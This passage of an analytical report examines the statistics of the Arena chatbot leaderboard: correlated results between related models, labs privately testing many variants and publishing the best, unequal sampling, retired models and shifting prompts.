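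The source of the correlated noise is also unsettled. Siblings may be strong on the same prompts or appeal to the same voters. When Bakshi and colleagues let each model's score vary across 20 prompt topics, the multipliers in the 2025 release rose, so broad topics don't explain the effect, though finer differences between prompts might. Different tastes among voters could also produce it, but the Arena data can't separate this from similarity within a single comparison.

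### Estimating correlations from votes alone

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had already added correlations between models to the Bradley-Terry formula, without specifying which models were related. It divides each score gap by the spread of the noise in that comparison. When the spread is small, the same score gap predicts a more lopsided result, as it does when k is high. The votes can't determine the individual correlations, because many sets of correlations imply the same spreads.

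One study fitted a statistical ranking method to 1.37 million Arena battles among 129 models. Adding three hidden factors, which can capture groups of models that behave alike, raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645. This reduced the typical error in a pair's predicted number of wins from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting. On the held-out tenth of the data, the error fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, and another measure of error rose slightly. Most of the improvement therefore did not carry over to the held-out votes.

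Ameli and colleagues also compared the rankings from 30 methods, which differed in how they treated ties and correlations. The two least similar rankings ordered about 2% of model pairs differently. Leading models kept stable positions, and most changes were lower in the rankings. Allowing for correlations affected the ranking more than the treatment of ties did.

Family labels simplify the problem by replacing hundreds of unknown numbers with a handful. On the older log, Bakshi and colleagues found that the three-factor method alone barely improved predictions of new votes. With six numbers added for family relations, it matched their much simpler correction on a random sample of held-back votes.

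### When three answers are on the menu

Testing the other half of Debreu's objection requires choices among more than two answers. Bakshi and colleagues had eight inexpensive models answer 200 Arena prompts, then had four other AI models pick the best answer from sets of two or three. They rotated the order of the answers and collected 138,400 judgments.

The test used two siblings and an unrelated model, the outsider. One menu contained all three. The other replaced one sibling with an unrelated model of similar strength. If Luce's condition holds, the odds of the outsider over the remaining sibling should be the same in both menus. If a near-copy takes votes mostly from its sibling, those odds should be higher when both siblings are present.

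The outsider's odds were higher for all four judges. The average shift in log-odds was +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which raises the odds by about a tenth. If two of three equally popular options were perfect copies, the outsider's odds would double, a shift of +0.69. The near-copies therefore had about a seventh of the effect that perfect copies have in Debreu's bus example.

The shift fell to +0.03 (−0.03 to +0.09) when the comparison was made within each prompt. Pooling different prompts can create the effect, as an extreme case shows. Suppose two siblings are equally good at coding, and both always beat the outsider on coding prompts and always lose to it on the rest. If half the prompts are about code, a vote between one sibling and the outsider splits evenly. Adding the other sibling gives each sibling 25% and the outsider 50%, as in the bus example, even though Luce's condition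 holds on every prompt. In the experiment, siblings also tended to succeed on the same prompts.

The judges GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed a clear shift of +0.12 within prompts, but the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative. So it is unclear from the experiment whether a near-copy changes an individual choice or only the total over many prompts. The experiment also used AI judges, and in the human choices from PRISM, the shift was clear for only one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

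### How far the scores move

Near-copies have little effect on the leaderboard as a whole. On the older log, allowing for family relations changed models' scores by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places in the Arena-style ranks, and no siblings swapped order. The effect was small mainly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determined the scores.

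On the 2025 release, a correction based on the similarity of answers moved some models by up to 21 points. This doesn't show that the problem grew between the two periods, because this correction, unlike the earlier one, adjusts every pair of models, not just relatives. It moved models with unusual answers most. The formula for k suggests why: if a model's answers resemble no other model's, all its battles are less decisive, and the ordinary fit places it too close to its opponents.

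The effect matters more to a lab checking whether its new version is better than the old one. On held-out votes from the older log, the ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the family correction roughly halved that error. But when Bakshi and colleagues applied the correction to the 2025 models without refitting it, the improvement in predicted wins was too small to distinguish from zero.

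Direct battles between the two versions avoid the problem. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 decisive direct battles were enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 percentage points. If the new version met only unrelated opponents, the estimate stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes the new version received.

### If families filled more of the pool

If Arena drew pairs at random from nine equally large labs, about 11% of battles would be between relatives, the same share as in the older log. With three equally large labs it would be a third. The averaging approximation from the previous section gives a rough idea of how this would change a model's lead over an unrelated model that has no relatives in the pool:

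extra lead ≈ (k − 1) × family's share of the pool × model's lead over its family's average

This assumes that every pair has equal weight and that win rates are not far from even. Suppose a lab's best model is 150 points above its models' average, and k is 1.06, the same-lab figure with ties counted as half wins. If the lab supplies a tenth of the pool, its best model gains about 1 point. If it supplies half, the gain is 4.5 points. Even if k is 1.19, the figure for versions, and the lab supplies half the pool, the gain is about 14 points. In each case, a model 150 points below the lab's average would lose as much.

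A crowded family therefore has more widely spread ratings, which raises the rating of a flagship with many weaker relatives. Two rival flagships with similar families would both rise, so the gap between them would change little. In this approximation, the multiplier does not change the gap between two models outside the family.

A family can still move that gap, as described earlier, if its members share an unusual pattern of results. Bakshi and colleagues found that members of the same family tend to do better or worse than their scores predict on the same topics, so such patterns are plausible. Their correction doesn't remove this effect on the gap, because it rescales the gaps between family members but still counts each member as a separate opponent.

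If 50 models in a pool of 100 shared exactly the same quirk, and it produced the typical misfit of 14 points, they would shift the gap between two models outside that group by about 10 points. Fifty unrelated models with quirks of that size would typically shift it by between 1 and 2 points, because their quirks would partly cancel.

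## Private testing and publishing only the best variant

The leaderboard shows only some of the models that labs enter. Before a release, a lab can test several private variants on Arena under code names, compare their scores and publish only the best one. Outsiders can't see this selection, and the more variants a lab tests, the higher its published score is likely to be.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a private variant collects votes until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the lab withdraws it. Arena sends the result to the lab and removes the variant. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. LMArena said in a launch post that code-named models help developers "learn about what to release publicly".

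### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how a team led by researchers at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, tried to count these variants. From January to March 2025, the team's script ran about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models to identify themselves. The script voted only for ties, and Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the count should not have affected the rankings.

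The team used answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta" to identify who had developed each private variant. It attributed 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. It also attributed ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic labs. Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta.

A model's answers about itself are imperfect evidence of who made it. Two of the variants that mentioned Llama belonged to Nvidia, which builds on Meta's models, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT. The team reassigned those, but it identified seven of Meta's 27 variants from only one to four answers each, and another 14 variants never gave an answer that showed who made them, so the count could be off by a few. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the team's claims but not this one.

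The team also suspected that the practice was older. In November 2024, a Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and a new Gemini version took it back on the 21st. Google could hardly have built a new model in that week, so it probably had several versions in testing, though this is only inferred from the timing.

The two sides disagree about why the numbers were so unequal. The team believed that only a few favoured labs knew they could test several variants. LMArena replied that any developer could do so, and that large labs test more because they build more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena had had a public policy on unreleased models since March 2024, but it promised in the same reply to "explicitly state" in future that every developer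 may test multiple variants, which suggests that the older policy had not made this clear.

### Llama 4 Maverick

According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one lab tested 27 private variants and then published a model that ranked second. The lab was Meta, and the model, released in April 2025, was a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one Meta offered for download.

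In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that the ranked model was an experimental version Meta had customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, put the downloadable version on Arena and said it would update its policies.

Picking the best of 27 variants would have raised Meta's score even if Meta had released that variant. The leaderboard also ranked a different model from the one people could download, which would have been misleading even if Meta had tested only one variant.

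### Picking the luckiest of equal variants

A lab can gain from private testing even if all its variants are equally good. Each variant meets different voters and different prompts, so the measured scores differ by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance error. For n votes in evenly matched battles it is 2/√n in log-odds, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* converts to Arena's scale:

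standard error = (400 / ln 10) × 2/√n ≈ 347/√n points

At 3,000 votes, the standard error of a variant's score is about 6.3 points. A single variant is as likely to score too high as too low, but the highest scorer among several has probably scored too high. If all N variants are equally good, the expected excess is the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the best of 50 equal variants scores about 14 points too high on average. The paper gives 17.7 because it uses √(2 ln N), which is an upper limit on the expected maximum.

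LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points for the same 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties could explain why this is lower than the formula's estimate. The formula treats every vote as decisive, but a tie counted as half a win adds no noise in an even match. If 35% of battles are ties, as Bakshi and colleagues found between unrelated models, the standard error falls to about 5 points and the gain from choosing the best of 50 falls to between 11 and 12 points.

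*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reached similar figures by resampling 4,676 real Arena battles. At a median of 163 votes per model, a lab that published the best of 27 variants would gain 45 points from noise. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the leaderboard, Messing projects a gain of 10 points.

New votes reduce this gain, because the winner's luck with its first voters doesn't carry over to later ones. Adding 3,000 new votes to the 3,000 from the private test shrinks a 14-point gain to 7 points, and adding 27,000 shrinks it to 1.4. If Arena counted only the new votes, the gain would disappear immediately.

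### Picking the variant that voters prefer

Private variants usually differ in more than luck, because labs vary the training data, the settings and the final stages of training. The highest scorer's lead then comes partly from luck and partly from voters liking the model more. Fresh votes don't remove the part that comes from voters' preference.

If the variants' true scores have standard deviation s and the measurement error has standard deviation e, the best measured score exceeds the variants' mean by an average of √(s² + e²) times the expected maximum. A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that excess reflects a higher true score. The table shows the result at 3,000 votes, with s set to 20 points in the last two columns.

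| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equal | Lasting gain, if s is 20 | Luck, if s is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 36 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

Luck matters less when the variants really differ, because it less often decides which one comes first. The table also shows that most of the gain comes from the first few variants. With a spread of 20 points, a lab that tests 27 variants gains about 42 points over an equally good rival that tests one, but only about 10 over a rival that tests ten.

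The 20-point spread is an example from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, not a measurement. Only the labs and Arena have the private scores needed to calculate the real spread.

LMArena regards the lasting gain as legitimate. It argues that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help labs find their best models. This is correct if "best" means the model that Arena's voters prefer, but that model isn't necessarily better at anything else. A variant can win because its answers are more accurate, or because they are longer, friendlier or more neatly formatted, and readers can't tell which from its score. Maverick is a difficult case for LMArena's argument because, by LMArena's own account, Meta had customised the ranked version to please voters.

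### The Aya-Vision experiments

The Cohere team also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's open models, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The team then compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both final candidates according to its internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

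LMArena objected that the team had left out the confidence intervals. It gives the scores of the identical copies as 1,054 and 1,069, with overlapping intervals of about ±20 and ±27. By the formula above, an interval of ±27 corresponds to only about 600 votes. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would score at least 15 points apart more than a third of the time.

The overlap is compatible with the team's point about selection. The copies were identical, so the whole difference between their scores was noise, and a lab that publishes the higher score benefits from that noise. But the overlap limits what the experiment can show. A single pair can't establish the average gain, and the gap would probably have been much smaller with 3,000 votes per copy.

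The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is less likely to be due to chance. If their intervals were as wide as those of the 8B copies, equally good models would end up that far apart only about 3% of the time, even though the two intervals would overlap. Voters therefore probably preferred one version. This suggests that two good candidates for the same release can differ by tens of points, but one pair gives little idea of the spread among Meta's 27 variants.

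### The disputed 100 points

The largest figure in the dispute comes from a simulation in the May 2025 preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The simulation drew the true scores of N variants from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 and kept the highest. It did this 100 times for each N from 1 to 50 and averaged the results. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but an appendix refers to the same graph and reports a gain of 50 points from testing 20.

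A gain of 100 points from testing 10 variants and a gain of 50 points from testing 20 can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. The first gain implies that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the second implies about 27.

LMArena objected that the team had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the result had nothing to do with Arena's data. The objection is sound because the spread assumed in the simulation determines the number of points it produces.

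*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the NeurIPS abstract nor the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for their talk state how many points selecting the best variant adds. The slides keep the Aya-Vision experiments and a second simulation, in which a lab with weaker models overtakes a stronger rival because only the weaker lab tests several variants. This happens whenever the gain from selection exceeds the difference between the labs.

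The two sides were largely arguing about different gains. LMArena's 11 points is a good estimate of the gain from luck, and Messing's calculation supports it, but it leaves out the gain from testing variants that really differ. The team's 100 points is a guess about that second gain. The team established that labs tested very unequal numbers of variants and that publishing the best one raises the expected score, but not that any lab gained 100 points.

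### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Leaderboard readers don't know how many variants a lab tested, so they can't tell how much to adjust its score for luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how many hidden variants a lab could have tested before its lead over a given rival stops being statistically convincing.

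A simple version of their idea works for Arena. If two models have 3,000 votes each, the standard error of the gap between them is about 9 points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a 15-point lead is significant if the leading lab tested only one variant. If the lab tested 27, the lead must be at least 26 points. A 20-point lead is still significant if the lab tested up to 3 variants, and a 25-point lead if it tested up to 18.

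These figures use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of variants and is valid no matter how similar the variants are. The figures account only for luck in the original votes, so new votes after release would lower the thresholds.

Yang and Chen mainly study fixed tests, in which every model answers the same questions. Near-copies make many of the same mistakes on these tests, so picking the best of several benefits less from luck than picking the best of several independent models. In their examples, 27 related variants need the same margin of safety as 5 to 19 independent ones. Perfect copies would get identical scores on a fixed test, so a lab would gain nothing by submitting several. On Arena, even perfect copies get different scores, as the Aya-Vision-8B pair did, because they face different prompts and voters.

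Ordinary noise can be a bigger problem than hidden variants. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed tests. Each claim was that one lab's model was better than the next-ranked model from another lab. Even assuming each lab had tested only one model, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support.

### Training on Arena's data

Private variants also give a lab more data, because the lab sees the prompts that visitors send to its models. When the Cohere team ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

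To estimate how much such data help, the team fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. It tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Llama 3.1 8B, they won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data improved results on Arena-like prompts but not on general knowledge.

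LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena and that no people voted in the experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that training on Arena data doubles a model's win rate on the live site. Some benefit is still plausible because visitors' questions recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### The rules in 2026

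In its reply to the critique, LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel, it would mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived after release. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows every developer to test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and offers them a sample of up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model.

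Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, still allows labs to test multiple variants, as does the wording in force in late October. Under both versions, Arena marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model has collected "enough fresh votes" after release, but neither version gives a number. This rule also covers labs that tested only a few variants, which the original promise did not. Neither version specifies whether Arena then drops the votes from the private test or adds the fresh ones to them, so some of the luck that helped the chosen variant score best in private testing may remain in its score.

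The 2026 rules also address mismatches between tested and released models, like the one with Maverick. A lab can get a score at launch by offering early access to its model on Arena, but it has to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and release that model within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

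The rules do little to limit selection. They set no maximum number of variants, and they don't require Arena to publish how many a lab tested or how the unreleased ones scored. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so private variants can take part in up to 80%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended a public limit, such as three variants per lab at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask labs for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the list before seeing any results. The number alone would not be enough, because their correction doesn't cover a lab that uses its first results to build its next variants and so is no longer choosing from a fixed list.

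## Unequal sampling and retired models

Arena has a limited number of votes to divide among its models. It samples some models more often than others, and it retires models, which stops their battles. Both decisions affect which pairs of models get votes and when.

### The published sampling rule

In 2024 Chiang and colleagues published a rule for choosing pairs. It makes the chance of drawing a pair proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair's win rate:

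chance of drawing the pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and v is an estimate of how much its results vary. For large n the difference is close to √v / (2n^1.5), so most new votes go to pairs that have few votes. With equal v, the rule draws a pair with 100 votes eight times as often as a pair with 400. It does not take into account the lab's name or the model's popularity.

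### The rates observed in early 2025

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found no evidence that Arena was using this rule. The team estimated each model's sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which the model appeared, from the battles it had collected to count private variants. It used only days with at least 100 collected battles and recorded, for each lab, the highest rate that any of the lab's models reached in a day.

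| Lab | Model with the highest rate | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private variant) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private variant) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private variant) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 24 of 182 | 13.2% |
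| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 23 of 182 | 12.6% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private variant) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private variant) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

Each battle compares two models, so if Arena sampled 60 models equally, each would appear in 2/60 of battles, or 3.3%. Reka's model got about that share, and Google's got ten times as much.

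The daily samples are small, so the true rate for GPT-4.5 could have been anywhere from about 25% to 43%, and the rate for Reka's model from about 1% to 8%. A lab with many models also has more chances to get a high count by luck, and Reka had only one model in the sample. Chance can't explain a tenfold difference, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

These figures are also peaks, and most models from the large labs stayed far below them. GPT-4o mini never exceeded 4.4%, and Claude 3 Opus never exceeded 1.7%. Being new clearly helped a model get sampled more, as GPT-4.5 reached its peak one day after the date in its name. But being new wasn't enough by itself. On 19 March 2025, OLMo 2 32B, a new open model from the non-profit Allen AI, appeared in five of the 151 battles collected, while Meta's private variant gaia appeared in 27.

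### Arena's reasons

In its reply to the critique, LMArena said that it samples the best models more often, whichever lab made them, "to improve the user experience". This reason is plausible, since visitors come partly for free access to leading models and might not return if they were mostly shown weak ones. The biggest labs often have several of the best models, so they get more battles.

New models get extra battles because Arena needs at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. The uncertainty rule would also give more battles to a newcomer with few votes. It would give fewer extra battles to a leading model that already has tens of thousands of votes, unless close rivals at the top still had few votes against each other.

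The two sides also disagreed about how far this favoured closed models. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of Arena's data and that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but under more restrictive licences, received 29.7%. The two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, and proprietary models received the other 61.4%.

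Arena's rules dated 30 April 2026 describe a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models. The policy in force in late October keeps "typically uniform" and still allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", but no longer gives those examples. Neither version states how large an adjustment can be. The only numerical limit is that at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Every other battle must include one public model, so public models fill at least 60% of all places in battles.

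### What unequal rates do to the scores

If one score per model explains all the win rates, unequal sampling affects only precision. Arena collected about 5,800 votes a day in early August 2024, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. At that volume, a model with a sampling rate of 34% would reach 3,000 votes in a day and a half, and a model with a rate of 3.3% would need 16 days. After a week, the standard errors of their scores would be about 3 points for the first model and 9.5 for the second. The second model's score would be as likely to be too high as too low.

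A long stay in the arena doesn't raise a model's score either. In a Bradley-Terry fit, each extra battle adds to the model's predicted wins as well as its actual ones, so a longer stay mainly narrows the interval around its score. Willison, summarising the critique, wrote that a model that stays longer has more chance to win and rise to the top, which would be true of a ranking by number of wins.

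When there is misfit, however, a frequently drawn opponent can shift every other model's score. If a model appears in 34% of battles and Arena draws its opponents evenly, the other models spend an average of about a fifth of their battles against it. Suppose one of those models does 14 points better against this opponent than its score implies, which is the typical misfit estimated earlier. In an unweighted fit, that adds about 3 points to its score. If the opponent appeared in only 3.3% of battles, the same misfit would add about 0.2 points.

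Arena's weighting is meant to remove this effect, as it did for the unevenly sampled pair in the earlier four-model example. In its current policy, Arena also promises that scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. This is correct for the scores that fit best when every pair counts equally, but it requires some votes on every pair. Chiang and colleagues guarantee their estimates of pairwise win rates only if the chances of selecting each pair settle down over time and every pair keeps at least some minimum chance, which a retired model's pairs do not.

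Weighting also makes scores less precise. Suppose a model has 1,000 votes against each of nine equally strong opponents and ten votes against a tenth opponent. If we treat the opponents' scores as known, an unweighted fit has a standard error of 3.7 points. Weighting all ten pairs equally raises it to 11.5 points, because the ten votes now determine a tenth of the score. Arena acknowledged this loss of precision when it changed the weighting in July 2025, and warned that wider intervals would produce more ties in the rankings.

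### How many models stopped receiving votes

By spring 2025, most of the models that Arena had ever ranked were inactive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 243 public models between 3 March and 23 April and counted 205 as inactive, meaning that they took part in an average of ten or fewer battles. Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired.

The paper describes all 205 models as "silently deprecated", but some of them seem to have been on the official list. It also reports that 64% of the silently retired models were open. That share matches the paper's other percentages only if about 167 models were inactive but unlisted, which is still more than three times the number on the list.

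Open models were more likely to be inactive. The rate was 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source models, compared with 80% for proprietary ones. That left about 20% of proprietary models active, compared with about 12% of open ones, and proprietary models made up most of the active pool, about 24 of the 38. The rates don't adjust for age or strength, so they don't show that Arena treated open models worse than proprietary models of the same age and strength.

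### What counts as retired

Part of the dispute is about what "retired" means. A model can disappear from the displayed leaderboard, or it can stop receiving battles while its score stays on display. The original policy, which LMSYS (2024) published in March and updated in May, covered only removal from the leaderboard. It allowed LMSYS to remove a model one month after the model was no longer publicly accessible, because the rankings relied on "live comparisons between models".

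Under a December 2024 policy quoted in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. *The Leaderboard Illusion* objects that nobody outside Arena could check this rule. The policy didn't define a series or specify whose prices counted, and "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough.

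In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the count of 205. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models from battle mode and to mark the retired ones. Its mid-2025 policy set up a public list of retired models, starting on 15 June 2025.

The current Arena policy defines a retired model as one withdrawn from battle mode, and Arena puts every retired model on the public list. Arena reserves the right to retire a model, for example when it is no longer publicly accessible, its series has a newer version, or several providers offer cheaper and strictly better models. The policy no longer includes the 3,000-vote minimum, and it still doesn't specify how much better or cheaper the other models must be. The list resolves the complaint about silent retirements if Arena also adds a model when it cuts that model's sampling rate to nearly zero.

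*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each of the three licence groups. This would equalise retirement rates, but if one group had many weak models, Arena would have to keep collecting votes on some of them to retain the same share of each group.

### When the prompts change

The mix of prompts has changed a great deal, so a retired model's record is not as good in 2026 as it was in 2023. If votes stayed valid, retirement would do little harm, because shared opponents would link the retired model to newer ones.

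*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of Arena prompts written in English fell from over 80% in the early months to nearly 50% by January 2025. The share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts made up 5% to 7% in 2023, reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The share of mathematics, coding and longer conversations also grew.

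The later language figures are less certain than the earlier ones because the public data the team used ended in August 2024. For the following months, the team relied on battles that Arena had shared with Cohere, all of which involved Cohere's models. If Arena picks models without regard to language, those battles should still be a fair sample of prompts, but a much smaller one.

Suppose one model is 100 points better than another in Chinese and equal to it in every other language. The overall gap is about 16 points when Chinese makes up 16.4% of prompts, and about 6 points when it makes up 6.2%. If Arena had retired one of the two models in March 2024, the direct votes between them would still reflect the larger gap.

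### When the voters change

Voters can also judge the same models differently over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested this with 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same. Within the same pair, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared in comparisons of the same voter at different times, and it persisted after adjustments for language, topic and difficulty.

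The order of the models was more stable. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and this share showed no trend. The 95% interval for its change over that year's seven and a half months of data runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. This is the best evidence that old votes can remain useful.

The result has two weaknesses here. First, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 percentage points in the months after May 2023, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its May level. A fall from 72% to 67% would shrink a gap of 164 rating points to 123. However, those early months had few votes and few models. Second, the result is an average over pairs, so it could stay flat even if a shift from English to Russian helped some strong models, hurt others and changed their order.

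The rise in "both are bad" votes can also affect scores directly if each one counts as half a win for both models, as in the study's own ratings. In a pair where the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, its overall win rate would drop from 61.5% to 59.2% if the share of decisive votes fell from 70% to 56%. The study found a fall of about that size during 2024. The stronger model's lead would shrink from 82 points to 65, even though voters who choose a winner prefer it as often as before. Votes on a model that retired early would therefore imply wider gaps than votes on the same pairs a few months later.

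The votes that Arena began taking from direct chats in 2026 have the opposite effect. Arena discards these battles when the visitor skips the vote, so every battle it counts has a winner. In these votes, the stronger model in the same pair would lead by 119 points. Models retired before March 2026 have no votes of this kind, so part of the difference between old and new results may come from the voting format.

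### A simulation with four models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* illustrates the combined effect of retirement and changing prompts with a simulation. It has four models and two kinds of task, with these win rates if we count ties as half a win:

| Pair | First model's win rate on task 1 | On task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
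| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

Most prompts in the first 1,000 simulated battles came from task 1, and the mix shifted towards task 2 in the next 1,000. In one version, all four models took part throughout. In the other, D was retired after the first 1,000 battles. The team fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all 2,000 battles in each version. Retiring D lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C.

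A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the first phase consists entirely of task 1, the second consists entirely of task 2, and every pair counts equally. If D stays, the order is A, B, D, C, and A leads B by 9 points. If D leaves, the order is B, A, C, D, and B leads A by 56 points.

B gains most because its win rate against D stays at 90%. If D had stayed, B would have lost 80% of their later battles, while A would have improved its record because it does better against D on task 2 than on task 1. D's ranking doesn't reflect its strength on the new prompts.

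The team calls the order with D present the true one, but which order is true depends on what the leaderboard is meant to measure. On task 2 alone, the order is A, D, B, C. A visitor whose prompts resemble the recent ones should therefore prefer D to B, yet even the ranking without retirement places D below B because the old votes still count. Keeping a model active reduces the distortion from old votes but doesn't remove it.

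The simulation shows that retirement can reorder the remaining models. It can't show how often this happens on Arena, because it uses invented, extreme win rates. B's win rate against D falls from 90% to 20%, a drop of more than 600 points on Arena's scale, as the prompts change from one task to the other. The gap between two real models can vary widely between narrow topics, as it does for GPT-4 and Llama 2 on Python games and film recommendations, but Arena's whole mix of prompts has not shifted from one such topic to another.

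In a milder shift with the same win rates, task 1 falls from 80% of prompts in the first phase to 50% in the second, roughly the size of the fall in English. The order is then B, A, C, D whether or not D retires. D's retirement still widens B's lead over A from 31 to 51 points, so the gap between two models can change considerably even when the order stays the same.

The small pool also exaggerates the effect, because each of the other models has only three opponents, including D. But Arena retires far more than one model. If many retired models have records from the same period and the same mix of prompts, their effects can add up, like those of a family of similar models.

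### Disconnected and thinly connected pools

Retiring models might also cut the links between old and new ones. Ford's 1957 condition for finite, unique scores rules out two failures. Both are easiest to see if we divide the models into two groups and raise every score in one group by the same amount.

If no model in one group has ever battled a model in the other, adding the same number of points to every rating in one group doesn't change the predictions for any battle that took place. The ratings fit the votes equally well whether the first group is 100 points ahead or 1,000 behind. The votes determine a ranking within each group but contain no information about the gap between the groups.

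The other failure occurs when the groups have met but one group has won every battle. Suppose the models within each group have equal ratings and one group won all ten battles. The chance of that record is 39% with a lead of 400 points, 91% with 800, and 99% with 1,200. It keeps rising as the lead grows, so no finite lead fits best. A single loss would fix this. With nine wins and one loss, the best-fitting lead is 382 points. A tie would also fix it, because it counts as a result in each direction.

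Ford's condition requires a chain of wins from every model to every other, meaning that each model has beaten the other directly, or has beaten an opponent that beat it, and so on. When the condition holds, the scores are finite and unique apart from the choice of zero. A few votes can be enough to satisfy it, but they may leave the scores very imprecise.

Suppose the only link between two groups is a pair of equally strong models with n decisive votes between them. The standard error of the gap between the groups is then at least 347/√n points. That minimum is 110 points with ten votes, 35 with 100 and 11 with 1,000. A chain of three such links with 1,000 votes each raises it to 19 points. Adding separate chains or more linking votes reduces the error, but more votes can't remove misfit. If the linking pair's result is 14 points away from what the other votes would imply, the gap between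 the groups moves by 14 points.

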